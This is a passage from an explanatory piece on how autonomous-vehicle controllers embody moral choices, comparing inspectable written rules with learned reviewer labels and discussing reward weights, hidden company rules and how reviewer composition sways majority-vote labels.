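The experiment illustrates how many decisions besides the labels can affect the controller. The team removed braking and accelerating from the available actions and defined the utilitarian standard as avoiding casualties. It gave the raters' preferences 70% of the weight in the reward and its own safety rules 30%. With other weights, the same two raters' preferences might have led to a different controller.

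### Comparing rules with labels

The main moral advantage of written rules is that people can inspect and challenge them. Anyone who reads about Waymo's school-bus correction, for example, can ask whether it might make a car block an ambulance. But outsiders know about that rule because Waymo had to file a recall notice, and companies keep most of their rules and weights private.

People who can read a rule may still not see what follows from it. The rewards that Knox and colleagues examined were short formulas written by experts, yet most of them gave a higher score to a car that crashed than to one that stayed parked. Written rules also miss cases, such as the police officer who waves the car across. An engineer may leave out a case because nobody thought of it, so a gap in the rules isn't always a moral decision.

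Labels can capture judgements that people find hard to put into words. A reviewer may recognise that a car has overtaken a cyclist too aggressively without being able to state the distance or speed at which overtaking becomes aggressive. With enough labelled clips, a network may learn the difference better than an engineer could specify it. But the trained controller mixes the judgements of the reviewers, the people who wrote their instructions and the people who selected the clips. If the car passes a cyclist too closely, nobody can trace that behaviour to one person's view of how cyclists should be treated.

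Developers could make this less of a problem by publishing the labelling guide, the severity weights and the rules for selecting clips. They could also record the reviewers' general backgrounds and how they disagree. Suppose 70% of drivers but only 30% of cyclists would approve a close pass. If nine in ten reviewers are drivers, about 66% of the reviewers will approve it, and a majority vote will mark it good. If all the reviewers are cyclists, the vote will mark it bad. A developer who keeps only the majority's mark can't later tell that the two groups disagreed.
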